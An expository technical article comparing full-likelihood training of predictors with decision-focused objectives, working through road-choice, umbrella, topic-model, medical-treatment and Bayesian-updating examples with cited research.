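# Training predictors on every observation or only on what decisions need

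## The two kinds of training objective

A predictor is a rule that takes what is known about a situation and returns a forecast, either a single number or a probability for each possible outcome. Training a predictor means adjusting its parameters to minimize a measure of error on past data, called the training objective. There are two broad kinds of objective. The usual kind is statistical and counts every error in predicting the data, however the forecasts will be used. The alternative counts only the errors that affect a particular decision.

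Route planning shows the difference. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) describes the standard arrangement, in which a model predicts the travel time on every stretch of a road network and a solver picks the fastest route from those predictions. A statistical objective penalizes a ten-minute error on a road that no sensible route would use as much as the same error on the main road into town, while a decision-based objective does not penalize the error on the unused road. The dispute is over when the statistical objective leads a model to reduce errors that don't matter to the decision, and what is lost by using the narrower decision-based objective.

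### Fitting the data

Let $P$ be the true distribution of an outcome $z$, and let $P_\theta$ be the distribution that a predictor with parameters $\theta$ assigns to it. The model class $\{P_\theta : \theta \in \Theta\}$ is the set of all predictors that training can choose from. It includes every slope and intercept if the predictor is a straight line, or every setting of the weights if it is a neural network of a given design.

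The log loss of a forecast is $-\log p_\theta(z)$, where $p_\theta(z)$ is the probability it assigned to the actual outcome $z$. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the total log loss on the data. If the observations are independent, these parameters also make the whole data set as probable as possible.

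Some log loss is unavoidable, because the world is partly random. The avoidable part is the KL divergence,

$$KL(P,P_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_P\left[\log p(z)-\log p_\theta(z)\right],$$

the expected extra log loss from using the model's distribution in place of the true one. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Given unlimited data, maximum likelihood therefore settles on the member of the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Ordinary least squares is a special case: if the model treats outcomes as bell-shaped noise of fixed width around a predicted mean, log loss is squared error up to constants.

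### Counting the cost of decisions

A decision problem adds a set of actions $w$ and a cost $c(w,z)$ for taking action $w$ when the outcome turns out to be $z$. The expected cost of an action is $v_0(w)=\mathbb{E}_P[c(w,z)]$, and $w^*$ is the action with the lowest. Regret is how much worse an action does than that, in expectation:

$$R(w)=v_0(w)-v_0(w^*).$$

A predictor affects the loss through the action it leads to. Someone who trusts $P_\theta$ takes the action $w_\theta$ that would have the lowest expected loss if $P_\theta$ were true.

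KL divergence and regret can rank errors in opposite orders. Suppose carrying an umbrella means a loss of 1 whatever the weather and getting soaked means a loss of 5, so carrying it is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 95% has a KL divergence of 0.32 but no regret, because both probabilities favor carrying the umbrella. If the true chance is 25%, a forecast of 15% has a KL divergence of only 0.034, nearly ten times smaller, but a regret of 0.25, because it favors leaving the umbrella at home, which raises the expected loss from 1 to 1.25.

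The two objectives, for data $z_1,\dots,z_n$, are then

$$\text{full-observation likelihood:}\quad \min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p_\theta(z_i)$$

$$\text{task-relevant:}\quad \min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c(w_\theta,z_i).$$

The upper line scores a model by how probable it made each observation. The lower line scores it by the cost, on each observation, of the action that is best under the model, so two models that lead to the same actions get the same score, however much their forecasts differ. Minimising expected cost also minimises expected regret, because the two differ by $v_0(w^*)$, which does not depend on $\theta$.

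Two-stage training fits the model using the upper formula, then optimises the decision based on the fitted model. Decision-focused learning fits the model using the lower formula. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023), from which this notation is taken, calls these two methods estimate-then-optimize and integrated-estimation-optimization. "Task-relevant" objectives include the lower formula as well as objectives that penalise errors about some quantity of interest, such as expected future reward, without involving a particular action.

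### Two roads

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial for operations researchers, gives the example of a driver choosing between two roads. One always costs 1. The other has a random cost that depends on a feature $x$, such as travel conditions, which ranges from 0 to 8. The fixed-cost road is better when $x$ is below about 1, and the uncertain road is better above that. A least-squares line through the cost data fits fairly well but puts the switching point at $x=4$. Another line fits much worse but correctly puts the switching point near 1.

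A simple example with the same two switching points shows how this happens. Suppose $x$ is spread evenly from 0 to 8, and the uncertain road costs 4.5 on average when $x$ is below 1 and 0.5 when it is above. A least-squares line always passes through the point of averages. The average $x$ is 4 and the average cost is $(4.5+7\times0.5)/8=1$, which equals the fixed road's cost, so the line crosses that cost at $x=4$. For every reading between 1 and 4, a driver who follows the line takes the fixed road at a cost of 1, although the uncertain road would cost 0.5 on average. The average trip costs 0.75, a third more than the best possible 0.5625.

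Sliding the same line down until it crosses 1 at $x=1$ makes every decision right, but raises its mean squared error from 1.18 to 2.14, excluding random noise, which adds the same amount to both. That is worse than ignoring $x$ and predicting the average cost every time, which scores 1.75. Any other downward-sloping line through that crossing point would lead the driver to the same decisions, so the decisions determine very little about the forecast.

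Liu modifies the example by raising the uncertain road's cost by 5 whenever $x$ is below 1. The new distribution is far from the old one in KL divergence, but the right decision stays the same because the road was already too expensive where its cost rose. With the numbers above, however, the least-squares line now crosses at about 4.85, further from the correct answer than before.

Liu recommends collecting observations with $x$ between 0 and 2, near the switch, rather than across the whole range. With the original costs and only data from that interval, plain least squares would cross at 1.5. A statistical objective can therefore recover much of the loss if someone who knows the decision chooses the data.

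The example is contrived, because a straight line cannot fit a cost that drops and then stays flat. An earlier example by Elmachtoub and Grigas has the same flaw in a milder form. It has two roads whose uncertain costs are both curved functions of the feature. The least-squares lines follow the 20 data points closely but cross in the wrong place. The lines fitted to decisions look nothing like the data, but they lead to the right choice at every data point because they only need to cross somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9.

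### When the objectives agree

The conflict disappears if the driver's model class is expanded to include functions with a step. Least squares then finds the averages of 4.5 and 0.5, with the step at 1, and the driver switches roads in the right place.

A model class is well specified if some setting $\theta_0$ makes $P_{\theta_0}$ equal to $P$, and misspecified if none does. In a well-specified class with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, maximum likelihood finds $\theta_0$, because only the true distribution has a KL divergence of zero. It therefore leads to $w^*$, which is by definition the best action under the true distribution. Decision-focused learning also arrives at $w^*$. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the regret of both methods goes to zero as the data grow, given some continuity conditions and a unique best answer for each method to converge to. The two methods agree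 on the action but need not produce the same forecast. In the umbrella problem, forecasts of 70% and 95% lead to the same action, so a decision-based objective scores them equally.

Control engineering has a similar result. Dörfler, Coulson and Markovsky (2021), in *Bridging direct & indirect data-driven control formulations via regularizations and relaxations*, treat the usual procedure as two nested optimisations. The inner one fits a model to recorded data, and the outer one finds the best control for that model. If the data are noise-free and rich enough to identify the system, and the model class contains that system, the nested problem reduces to the true control problem. Outside such special cases, they regard the procedure as generally suboptimal.

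A model that is nearly right also has limited regret. If costs vary by at most $C$, Pinsker's inequality implies that regret is at most $C\sqrt{2\,KL(P,P_\theta)}$. This is probably the best argument for the likelihood objective, since the bound holds for every decision problem with costs in that range, including ones nobody anticipated during training. The bound can be loose. For the 15% rain forecast above, it is 1.3, while the actual regret is 0.25.

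It gets much looser when decisions follow one another. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience to choose actions that bring in reward, and some agents do so by first fitting a model of their environment, usually by maximum likelihood. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, give the justification for that practice as a bound:

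$$|J_{\hat M}(\pi)-J_M(\pi)|\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}}+2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\right).$$

The left side is the gap between the total reward that the learned model $\hat M$ predicts for a way of acting $\pi$ and the total that $\pi$ would actually earn. On the right, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in a single step, $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay, $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ is the model's average KL divergence on the situations in its data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ limits how far $\pi$ departs from the behaviour that produced the data.

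If $\gamma=0.99$ and $\pi$ is exactly the behaviour that produced the data, guaranteeing an error below 1% of the largest possible total requires a KL divergence under about $5\times10^{-9}$. A model of a complicated environment can't be expected to get that close, though real errors are often far smaller than a worst-case bound permits.

### What separates them

Misspecification is the cleanest case. When no member of the class is true, Elmachtoub and colleagues show that the regret of two-stage training converges to some number $\kappa^{ETO}$ and that of decision-focused learning to some $\kappa^{IEO}$, with

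$$\kappa^{ETO}\ \ge\ \kappa^{IEO}\ \ge\ 0.$$

The theorem holds almost by definition. With unlimited data, decision-focused learning picks the member of the class that leads to the action with the lowest expected loss. Maximum likelihood picks the member closest to the true distribution in KL divergence, which can at best lead to an equally good action. For the straight lines in the two-road example, the limits are 0.1875 for maximum likelihood and 0 for decision-focused learning. The theorem does not give the size of the gap in general, and the gap can be zero, since a class can be wrong in ways that don't affect any decision.

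Limited capacity often has the same effect in practice, because a model too small to hold everything has to leave something out, and the objective determines what it leaves out. Wei and colleagues point out that in complex environments, either problem can keep a model's error above zero even with infinite data.

Limited data, by contrast, can favour either objective. The losses from actions are a coarser signal than the observations, so decision-focused learning discards information. Liu notes that this slows learning when the model class is well specified.

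Optimisation is rarely perfect either. The loss from the resulting decision often stays flat and then jumps as the parameters change, so ordinary gradient methods have little information about how to adjust the parameters.

### Where the question arose

Several fields ran into this more or less separately. In system identification, engineers fit equations to a plant's recorded inputs and outputs, then design a controller from the equations. According to *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020), this approach assumed that experiments covered every state and action, that data was practically unlimited, and that the model was accurate enough everywhere to serve any later task. Control theorists came to see models as approximations and to ask what a given approximation was for. By 2005, when Gevers reviewed the field in *Identification for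 Control*, fitting models with the controller in mind had been a separate topic for about fifteen years.

In economic forecasting, Bengio (1997) argued in *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion* that a trading system should be trained directly on its profits. Once a network has minimised its prediction error, the derivative of profit with respect to its parameters is generally still not zero, so some adjustment would raise profit on the training data. Whether the gain carries over to new data has to be tested, and he did so on 35 large Canadian companies.

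The working-paper version, Bengio (1998), reports that over six years of test data, from 1989 to 1995, buying and holding the stocks returned 6.8% a year. A small neural network trained on squared error returned 9.7% on average over ten runs, and one trained on profit net of transaction costs returned 14.2%. The profit-trained network also learned its trading rule together with its forecasts, while the other network's forecasts went into a rule whose thresholds Bengio had set by hand. Some of the difference between the two networks' returns may therefore come from the better rule.

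Operations researchers took up the question on a large scale in the 2010s. Elmachtoub and Grigas provided a loss function for any problem with a linear objective, such as finding the shortest path. In reinforcement learning, Lambert and colleagues named the problem "objective mismatch". They pointed out that researchers had adopted maximum likelihood from system identification without the conditions that made it safe there, because an agent learning a task collects as little data as it can, mostly along the paths it already takes towards its goal.

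## How a limited model divides its capacity

The log loss of a whole observation is the sum of the log losses of its parts. If an observation consists of variables $x_1,\dots,x_n$, then

$$-\log_2 p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 p_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

With base-2 logarithms, each term is measured in bits. Saving a bit on any variable lowers the total by the same amount, whatever the variable is used for. A model with enough capacity can minimize every term, but one with too little gets the lowest total by storing whatever information saves the most bits.

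### The wallpaper and the bridge

Suppose a driver visits a different town on each trip. Before each trip, a navigation model receives a report with two facts: whether the inn's wallpaper is red or blue, which are equally likely, and whether the bridge into town is closed, which happens 10% of the time. The model can store only one bit of the report.

The average log loss is 1 bit if the model doesn't store the wallpaper and $-0.1\log_2 0.1-0.9\log_2 0.9=0.469$ bits if it doesn't store the bridge. Likelihood training therefore makes the model store the wallpaper.

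Suppose the penalty is 10 for crossing a closed bridge, 2 for taking a detour and 0 for crossing an open bridge. A driver who knows only the wallpaper should always head for the bridge, for an expected penalty of $0.1\times 10=1$. A driver who knows whether the bridge is open takes the detour only when the bridge is closed, for an expected penalty of $0.1\times 2=0.2$.

| Stored bit | Log loss remaining | Expected cost per trip |
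|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper | 0.469 bits | 1 |
| Bridge | 1 bit | 0.2 |

The model with less than half the log loss leads to five times the travel cost. Increasing the cost of crossing a closed bridge wouldn't change what a model stores under likelihood training. If that cost were 1,000, the uninformed driver would detour on every trip at a cost of 2, ten times the informed driver's cost, but the log losses would be the same.

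A cleverer code doesn't help either. One bit of memory can reduce log loss by at most one bit, and storing the wallpaper color already does that. Only one other yes-or-no code does as well. It groups "red and open" with "blue and closed", groups the other two combinations together, and records which group the report was in. Knowing the group leaves the chance of a closed bridge at 10%.

### One label among many words

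The same arithmetic applies to joint models of many features and one label. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of a few topics, where a topic is a set of word probabilities. A supervised topic model also uses the mixture to predict a label, such as whether a film critic liked the film. The standard training objective is the joint likelihood of words and label. Perfectly predicting a yes-or-no label at even odds saves 1 bit, the same as saving 0.002 bits per word in a 500-word review. *Semi-Supervised Prediction-Constrained Topic Models* (Hughes, Hope and colleagues, 2018) reports that this objective typically produces topics indistinguishable from those learned from the words alone.

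A small test demonstrates this with a nine-word vocabulary laid out in a 3-by-3 grid. Each of the 500 documents mixes four topics that look like bars on the grid. A random fifth of the documents get a positive label and one occurrence of a signal word in the corner. That word determines the label and is unrelated to the bars. With only four topics, the joint-likelihood solution predicts labels no better than chance.

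Their remedy, prediction-constrained training, looks for the best model of the words $x_d$ among those that predict the labels $y_d$ well enough:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_d -\log p_\theta(x_d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_d -\log p_\theta(y_d\mid x_d)\le\epsilon.$$

In practice they minimise the words' log loss plus $\lambda$ times the labels' log loss. Setting $\lambda=1$ recovers the joint likelihood, and they suggest values around the number of words in an average document. On the grid, with $\lambda$ at 10 or more, the trained model devoted a topic to the signal word. A model trained on the labels alone also predicted them well, but its topics captured nothing useful about the bars.

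An older workaround copies the label many times into each document until it weighs as much as the words. This differs from prediction-constrained training because the model learns to infer a document's topics from the words and the copied labels together, but in use it has only the words. *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models* (Hughes, Weiner and colleagues, 2017) shows the difference with 350 points on a line and a model limited to two bell-shaped clusters. From left to right, there are 175 points with evenly mixed labels, 100 positive points and 75 negative ones. Training on joint likelihood puts one cluster on the mixed group and the other across both groups to its right, and gets about half the labels wrong. Copying the labels lowers the error to roughly 40%, however many copies are used. Prediction-constrained training with $\lambda=4$ puts a narrow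 cluster on the positive points and a wide one over everything else. Its error is about 25%, which is close to the minimum because nothing separates the labels in the mixed group.

On real text the gap is much smaller. Hughes and colleagues predicted seven attributes of restaurants, such as whether they deliver, from Yelp reviews. They measured each method by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. With 50 topics, the average AUC was 0.867 for ordinary topics, which are learned from words alone, and 0.879 for prediction-constrained topics. Plain logistic regression on the words reached 0.896. Every method did worse at predicting which of ten antidepressants would work for a patient, using the records of 64,431 people. The averages were about 0.60 for 200 ordinary topics, 0.635 for 100 prediction-constrained topics and 0.59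 for logistic regression. Words in real text mostly carry some information about the label, so a model fitted only to the words still captures a good part of it.

In *Prediction Focused Topic Models Via Vocab Filtering*, Kunes, Ren and Doshi-Velez discard words that hurt prediction, so the topics no longer have to account for them. This makes the problem smaller instead of reweighting it.

### From labels to treatments

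Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *POPCORN*, extended the method to medical decisions, where the quantity to protect is the outcome of a whole course of treatment. Their model places a patient in one of $K$ hidden states. Each state has its own bell curve for every measurement and its own chances of leading to the other states under each treatment. A planning algorithm then works out the best policy for the model, meaning a rule for choosing treatments. The objective is

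$$\max_\theta\ \log p_\theta(\text{observations}\mid\text{actions})+\lambda V(\pi_\theta),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that the planner finds for the model $\theta$ and $V$ is an estimate of the reward it would really earn. With $\lambda=0$ this is two-stage training, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches training on decisions alone. Since nobody can try out a new policy on patients at every training step, they estimate $V$ from past records, with more weight on the cases where the doctors happened to act as the policy would.

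The first tests used the tiger problem, a standard puzzle in planning under uncertainty. One of two doors hides a tiger. Opening the safe door earns 1, opening the other loses 5, and listening for a clue loses 0.1. In one version, listening returns two numbers. The useful one centres on 0 or 1 depending on which door is safe, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The other also centres on 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but is unrelated to the doors. The model had two hidden states, but describing both numbers takes four.

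Likelihood training should use the model's limited capacity to track the irrelevant number, because that saves more bits. When the model tracks a number and knows the state, it can predict each reading with a narrow bell curve instead of a wide one. This saves $\tfrac12\log_2(1+0.25/\sigma^2)$ bits per reading, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the narrow curve. The saving is 0.96 bits for the useful number and 2.35 for the irrelevant one. Two-stage training achieved the highest likelihood but failed at the game, while POPCORN learned a much better policy. In another version, both numbers were equally noisy, but 80% of the useful readings were missing. Tracking the useful number then saves only 0.19 bits per step on average, and two-stage training again did worse than POPCORN.

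The remaining version contains no irrelevant number. Listening returns a single reading, which is negative if the first door is safe and positive if the second is. The pooled readings, however, look like a narrow bell curve around 0 mixed with a wide one around 1. Two-stage training fitted those two curves, giving a log likelihood of −0.76 and a policy value of −0.57 per game. POPCORN's two states roughly separated negative readings from positive ones, giving a worse log likelihood of −0.92 but a better policy value of 0.50. A limited model can evidently waste capacity on the shape of a relevant variable's distribution, as well as on irrelevant variables.

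A simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was a harder test because it has 1,440 true states and the models had only five. No method came near the best possible policy, and the two-stage policy barely beat choosing treatments at random. POPCORN did better than the two-stage policy and about as well as training on decisions alone, and it had a much higher likelihood than training on decisions alone.

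Futoma and colleagues also used records of 10,142 intensive-care stays by patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The model again had five states, with nine measurements and 20 combinations of fluids and drugs. Two-stage training produced five states with nearly the same blood pressure, so its policy recommended similar treatment for most patients. Training on decisions alone produced well-separated states, but some of its errors in forecasting blood pressure and urine output were several orders of magnitude larger than the other methods'. POPCORN fell between the two. Its policy had a higher estimated value than that of two-stage training, and its forecasts were often nearly as good when $\lambda$ was small. When the researchers changed the goal to keeping lactate low, without refitting the patient models, those from POPCORN and two-stage training still worked reasonably well, but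 the one trained on decisions alone did not.

The hospital result is the weakest of these because its policy values are estimates from old records, whereas the tiger and sepsis policies were tested in the actual simulators. The estimates were so noisy that the researchers had to penalise policies whose estimate rested on few patients and rule out any treatment that doctors chose less than 3% of the time.

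### The fewest bits for a given loss of value

These experiments fix a model's size and compare objectives. One can also fix the acceptable loss and work out how little a model needs to store. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) do this for reinforcement learning in *Deciding What to Model*, using rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression.

Let $M$ be the true environment, which the agent is uncertain about, and $\tilde M$ a simplified version of it. The mutual information $I(M;\tilde M)$ is the average number of bits that $\tilde M$ carries about $M$. A distortion function $d(M,\tilde M)$ measures the harm in using one for the other. The rate-distortion function is the smallest number of bits that keeps the expected distortion within a limit $D$:

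$$\mathcal R(D)=\inf_{\tilde M}\ I(M;\tilde M)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[d(M,\tilde M)]\le D.$$

The choice of distortion function determines which details are worth keeping. Arumugam and Van Roy use two distortion functions. The first compares the expected values of a chosen set of policies in the two environments, which is an approximate form of value equivalence. The second is the largest squared difference between the environments, over all situations and actions, in the value of an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

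In the bridge example, the distortion can be defined as the driver's extra cost per trip compared with a fully informed driver. Zero extra cost requires 0.469 bits per trip, averaged over many trips. An extra cost of 0.8 requires no bits, because it is the a driver incurs by always heading for the bridge. An extra cost of 0.18 requires only about 0.26 bits, which is enough for the driver to detour on 90% of the days when the bridge is closed and 6% of the days when it is open. The wallpaper takes up no bits anywhere on the curve, whereas reproducing the whole report takes 1.469 bits.

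Their algorithm, value-equivalent sampling, modifies an established method called posterior sampling, in which an agent repeatedly draws a possible environment from its beliefs and acts as if that one were real. At the start of each episode, or run of $H$ steps, the agent does the following:

1. It takes its current beliefs about the environment and finds the compression that meets the limit $D$ with the fewest bits.
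2. It draws one possible environment at random from those beliefs.
3. It passes that environment through the compression to get a simplified one.
4. It computes the best policy for the simplified environment.
5. It follows that policy for the episode and records what happens.
6. It updates its beliefs about the true environment by Bayes' rule.

Ordinary posterior sampling plans for the environment it samples, without compressing it first. It keeps exploring until it has learned everything that affects the best policy, even details that add little value.

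The regret bound can start from a capacity instead of a limit on distortion. Let $\mathcal D(R)$ be the lowest expected distortion achievable with $R$ bits, using the distortion based on optimal action values. Over $K$ episodes with rewards between 0 and 1 per step,

$$\text{expected total regret}\ \le\ \sqrt{\bar\Gamma K R}+2K(H+1)\sqrt{\mathcal D(R)}.$$

The square-root term is the reward lost while learning the simplified environment. It grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The other term is the reward lost because the environment was simplified, and this loss recurs in every episode, however many there are. With ten steps per episode and typical errors of 0.01 in the action values, it is at most 0.22 per episode, out of a possible 10. A larger $R$ increases the learning term and reduces the permanent one.

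The constant $\bar\Gamma$ caps the information ratio, the agent's squared regret in an episode divided by the information it gains. The theorem assumes that such a cap exists, and Arumugam and Van Roy leave the proof to later work. They also leave open how to run the algorithm on large problems, though they note in a companion paper, *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that finding the best compression is feasible when there is a finite list of simplified environments to choose from. A gap that seems more serious for an argument about small agents is that Steps 1 and 6 require full beliefs about the true environment, so the algorithm limits what the agent sets out to learn but not what it has to hold in memory.

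Their main illustration also needs correcting. An agent acts in $N$ environments at once, and the $n$th gives a reward of at most $1/n$ per step. They suggest that the agent can learn the first few and ignore the rest, because the rest contribute a negligible amount. But the sum of $1/n$ grows without bound. With a million environments, the first thousand give a total reward of at most 7.5 per step, and the others up to 6.9. The illustration would work if the maximum reward fell as $1/n^2$, because all the environments after the first thousand would then add less than 0.001 per step in total.

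Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) observe in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* that learning the simplified target never requires more bits than identifying the environment in full. The number of bits saved depends entirely on how much of the environment has little bearing on value.

In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) simulate a one-step relative of the algorithm, in which an agent picks one of three options and incurs a penalty for each unit of information about the environment that affects its choice. Its beliefs about the three rewards centre on −1, 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. When the penalty is small, the agent explores all three options, much as in posterior sampling. As the penalty rises, it drops the worst option, then the middle one, and settles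 on the best. At very high penalties, the simulated choices move towards equal probabilities. That last result can't be optimal under the stated objective, because the agent needs no information to always pick the option with the highest expected reward. The likely cause is the iterative solver, which starts from equal probabilities and moves away from them very slowly when the penalty is high.

### Where the argument fails

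The conflict depends on capacity being scarce. With two bits of memory, the navigation model stores both the wallpaper and the bridge, and the driver loses nothing. Hughes and colleagues observed the same effect with pixel documents generated from 26 letter shapes and four background patterns, where the task was to detect whether a document contained a vowel. With ten topics, models trained mainly on the pixels used their topics for the more numerous consonants and classified poorly. With more than 30 topics, good topic models trained without labels classified very well.

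It also depends on sharing. Suppose one set of parameters, $\theta_r$, affects only the relevant variables and another, $\theta_s$, only the irrelevant ones. The total log loss is then

$$L(\theta_r,\theta_s)=L_r(\theta_r)+L_s(\theta_s),$$

and minimising the sum minimises each part separately. Adding wallpaper to the data can't make such a model any worse at predicting bridges. In the tiger problem, a model with a separate two-valued state for each number would track both. The two numbers compete only because they have to share the same two states. Separate parameters don't cure everything, though. They would not have helped in the version with a single reading, where the trouble lay in the shape of the relevant variable itself.

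Even when parameters are shared, data that look irrelevant may teach a model something useful for the task. This matters because labels are often scarce while raw text is plentiful. Hughes and colleagues kept only 5% or 10% of the labels on about 4,000 film reviews. With so few labels, 100 topics learned from all the text predicted the critics' verdicts better than two supervised topic models trained only on the labelled reviews. Prediction-constrained training, which used all the text and the few labels, did better still and beat logistic regression. The words that tend to occur together in reviews are evidently related to whether the critic liked the film, and a model can learn which words occur together without any labels.

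Unlabelled data help, but they also compete for the model's capacity. In another test by Hughes and colleagues, 5,000 points form two obvious clumps, and the label depends on a thin band running across both. A model with two clusters can describe either the clumps or the band. When every point was labelled, $\lambda=4$ was enough to make the model find the band, but when only 3% were labelled, $\lambda$ had to be far above 64.

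## How Bayesian updating divides belief

Maximum likelihood picks one hypothesis from the model class, while Bayesian updating divides belief among all of them and shifts it as data arrive. The shares must add up to one, so a hypothesis can gain belief only if others lose it. Data irrelevant to a decision can therefore do harm, even when memory is unlimited, by shifting belief away from the hypotheses that best predict what the decision depends on.

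Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, a review, give the standard rule. The posterior probability of a hypothesis, meaning its probability after the data, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to all the data. Dividing the rule for hypothesis $A$ by the rule for hypothesis $B$ cancels the constant of proportionality:

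$$\frac{P(A\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)}{P(B\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\,\exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p_A(z_i)-\log p_B(z_i)\right]\right),$$

where each probability is conditional on the earlier observations. The exponent is $B$'s total log loss minus $A$'s. Every observation enters that total on the same terms, so many irrelevant ones can outvote a few that matter.

### A hundred rooms and one bridge

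Suppose the driver's daily report now lists the wallpaper color in 100 inn rooms and whether the bridge is open. Each room's wallpaper is red with probability 0.6, the bridge is open with probability 0.9, and all of these are independent. The driver starts with equal belief in two hypotheses, one right only about the wallpaper and the other right only about the bridge.

| Observation | True frequency | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | A's expected gain per day |
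|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wallpaper (100 rooms) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +2.01 |
| Open bridge | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.37 |

The gains are in nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. A gains only $0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5}=0.020$ nats on each room, but there are 100 rooms. It loses $0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.368$ nats on the bridge, so its net gain is about 1.65 nats a day. After ten days A leads by 16.46 nats, which puts the odds in its favour at $e^{16.46}$, or about 14 million, to one.

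That figure varies a lot by chance. One standard deviation either way gives odds between about 19,000 and 10 billion to one. Even so, the chance that B is ahead after ten days is under 1%.

In the earlier bridge example, the penalty is 10 for crossing a closed bridge and 2 for a detour, so the driver should head for the bridge when the chance that it is open exceeds 80%. A driver who believes A detours every day for a penalty of 2, while one who believes B heads for the bridge and has an average penalty of 1. More data only makes the driver surer of A, the wrong hypothesis. If there were 18 rooms or fewer, updating would favor B instead.

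### The missing hypothesis

A third hypothesis, C, gives red wallpaper a probability of 0.6 and an open bridge 0.9. Its log odds rise by 0.37 nats a day against A and 2.01 against B. After ten days, the odds favor C over A by about 40 to one and over B by about 560 million to one. If all three hypotheses start with equal probability, the driver's forecast for the bridge typically passes 80% after about three days. If C starts with a thousandth of A's prior probability, the forecast takes about 22 days to pass 80%.

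So the trouble came from the list of hypotheses, neither of which was true. More generally, let $r$ be the bridge's frequency and $s$ the wallpaper's. If the list includes every pairing of the two, and the prior treats them as independent, then

$$P(r,s\mid\text{data})\ \propto\ \left[P(r)\,p_r(\text{bridge data})\right]\times\left[P(s)\,p_s(\text{wallpaper data})\right],$$

and the wallpaper has no effect at all on beliefs about the bridge. This is the Bayesian version of giving a model separate parameters for separate variables.

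Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal of prediction, takes this as far as possible. It combines the forecasts of all programs that reproduce the data so far, with weights that shrink exponentially as programs get longer. It would take unlimited computation, so nobody can run it. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, an online essay about what to do instead, observes that people cope partly by ignoring most of their data and predicting only the important parts.

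The essay suggests modelling the part of interest and using a standard noise distribution for the rest. If A and B both use the same noise distribution for the wallpaper, its terms cancel, and the odds favour B by 40 to one after ten days. But someone has to decide beforehand what counts as noise.

### Hypotheses about part of the data

A hypothesis could also stay out of matters on which it has nothing to offer. Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, study forecasters they call specialist experts, who may abstain at any step. A learner combines the forecasts of the experts who don't abstain, using a weight for each expert. After the outcome $\omega_t$, the weight of each expert $n$ who made a forecast changes to

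$$w_t^n=w_{t-1}^n\,\exp\left(\eta\left[\lambda(\pi_t,\omega_t)-\lambda(\gamma_t^n,\omega_t)\right]\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the loss function, $\pi_t$ the learner's forecast, $\gamma_t^n$ the expert's, and $\eta$ a constant that depends on the loss. The weights of the others stay the same. Abstaining is therefore equivalent to copying the combined forecast, since the two losses then cancel. For log loss $\eta$ is 1, the combined forecast is a weighted average, and if nobody ever abstains the method is Bayes' rule.

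For any data, the learner's total log loss on the steps where an expert made a forecast exceeds that expert's by at most $-\ln p^n$, where $p^n$ is the expert's starting share of the weight.

Suppose the driver starts with A, B and a specialist that forecasts only the bridge, at 0.9, each with a third of the weight. A wallpaper observation shifts weight only between A and B, so the most A can gain from wallpaper is B's third. On the bridge, the specialist gains 0.37 nats a day on A. The driver's forecast typically passes 80% after about five days, and its total log loss on the bridge never exceeds the specialist's by more than $\ln 3$, or 1.1 nats. With only A and B, the driver would keep losing about 0.37 nats a day forever.

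*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) takes the idea further by using incomplete models. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over the whole sequence of observations, where convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. It contains every distribution with some property and leaves everything else unspecified. Kosoy's example is a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it and the others may follow any pattern, however complicated. An ordinary Bayesian would also need a hypothesis about those other bits.

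Kosoy builds a forecaster by imagining a betting market. The forecast is a distribution over the entire future. It sets the price of every bet so that each would break even on average if the forecast were right. For each incomplete model, some gamblers place bets that make money on average if the model is true and the forecast violates it. For instance, if the forecast gives a 0.5 probability that the bridge is open, a gambler who relies on the 90% model can pay 0.5 for a ticket worth 1 when the bridge is open, and make 0.4 per ticket on average if the model is true.

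The forecaster then sets prices at which the gamblers' combined bets cannot make a profit, whatever happens next. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. Because every gambler has a limited budget and a fixed share in the combination, no single gambler can win without limit if the combination never profits. But a forecast that kept violating a true incomplete model would let that model's gamblers win without limit. The forecast therefore converges, with probability 1, to every true incomplete model on the list. The list can be infinite, provided its entries can be numbered.

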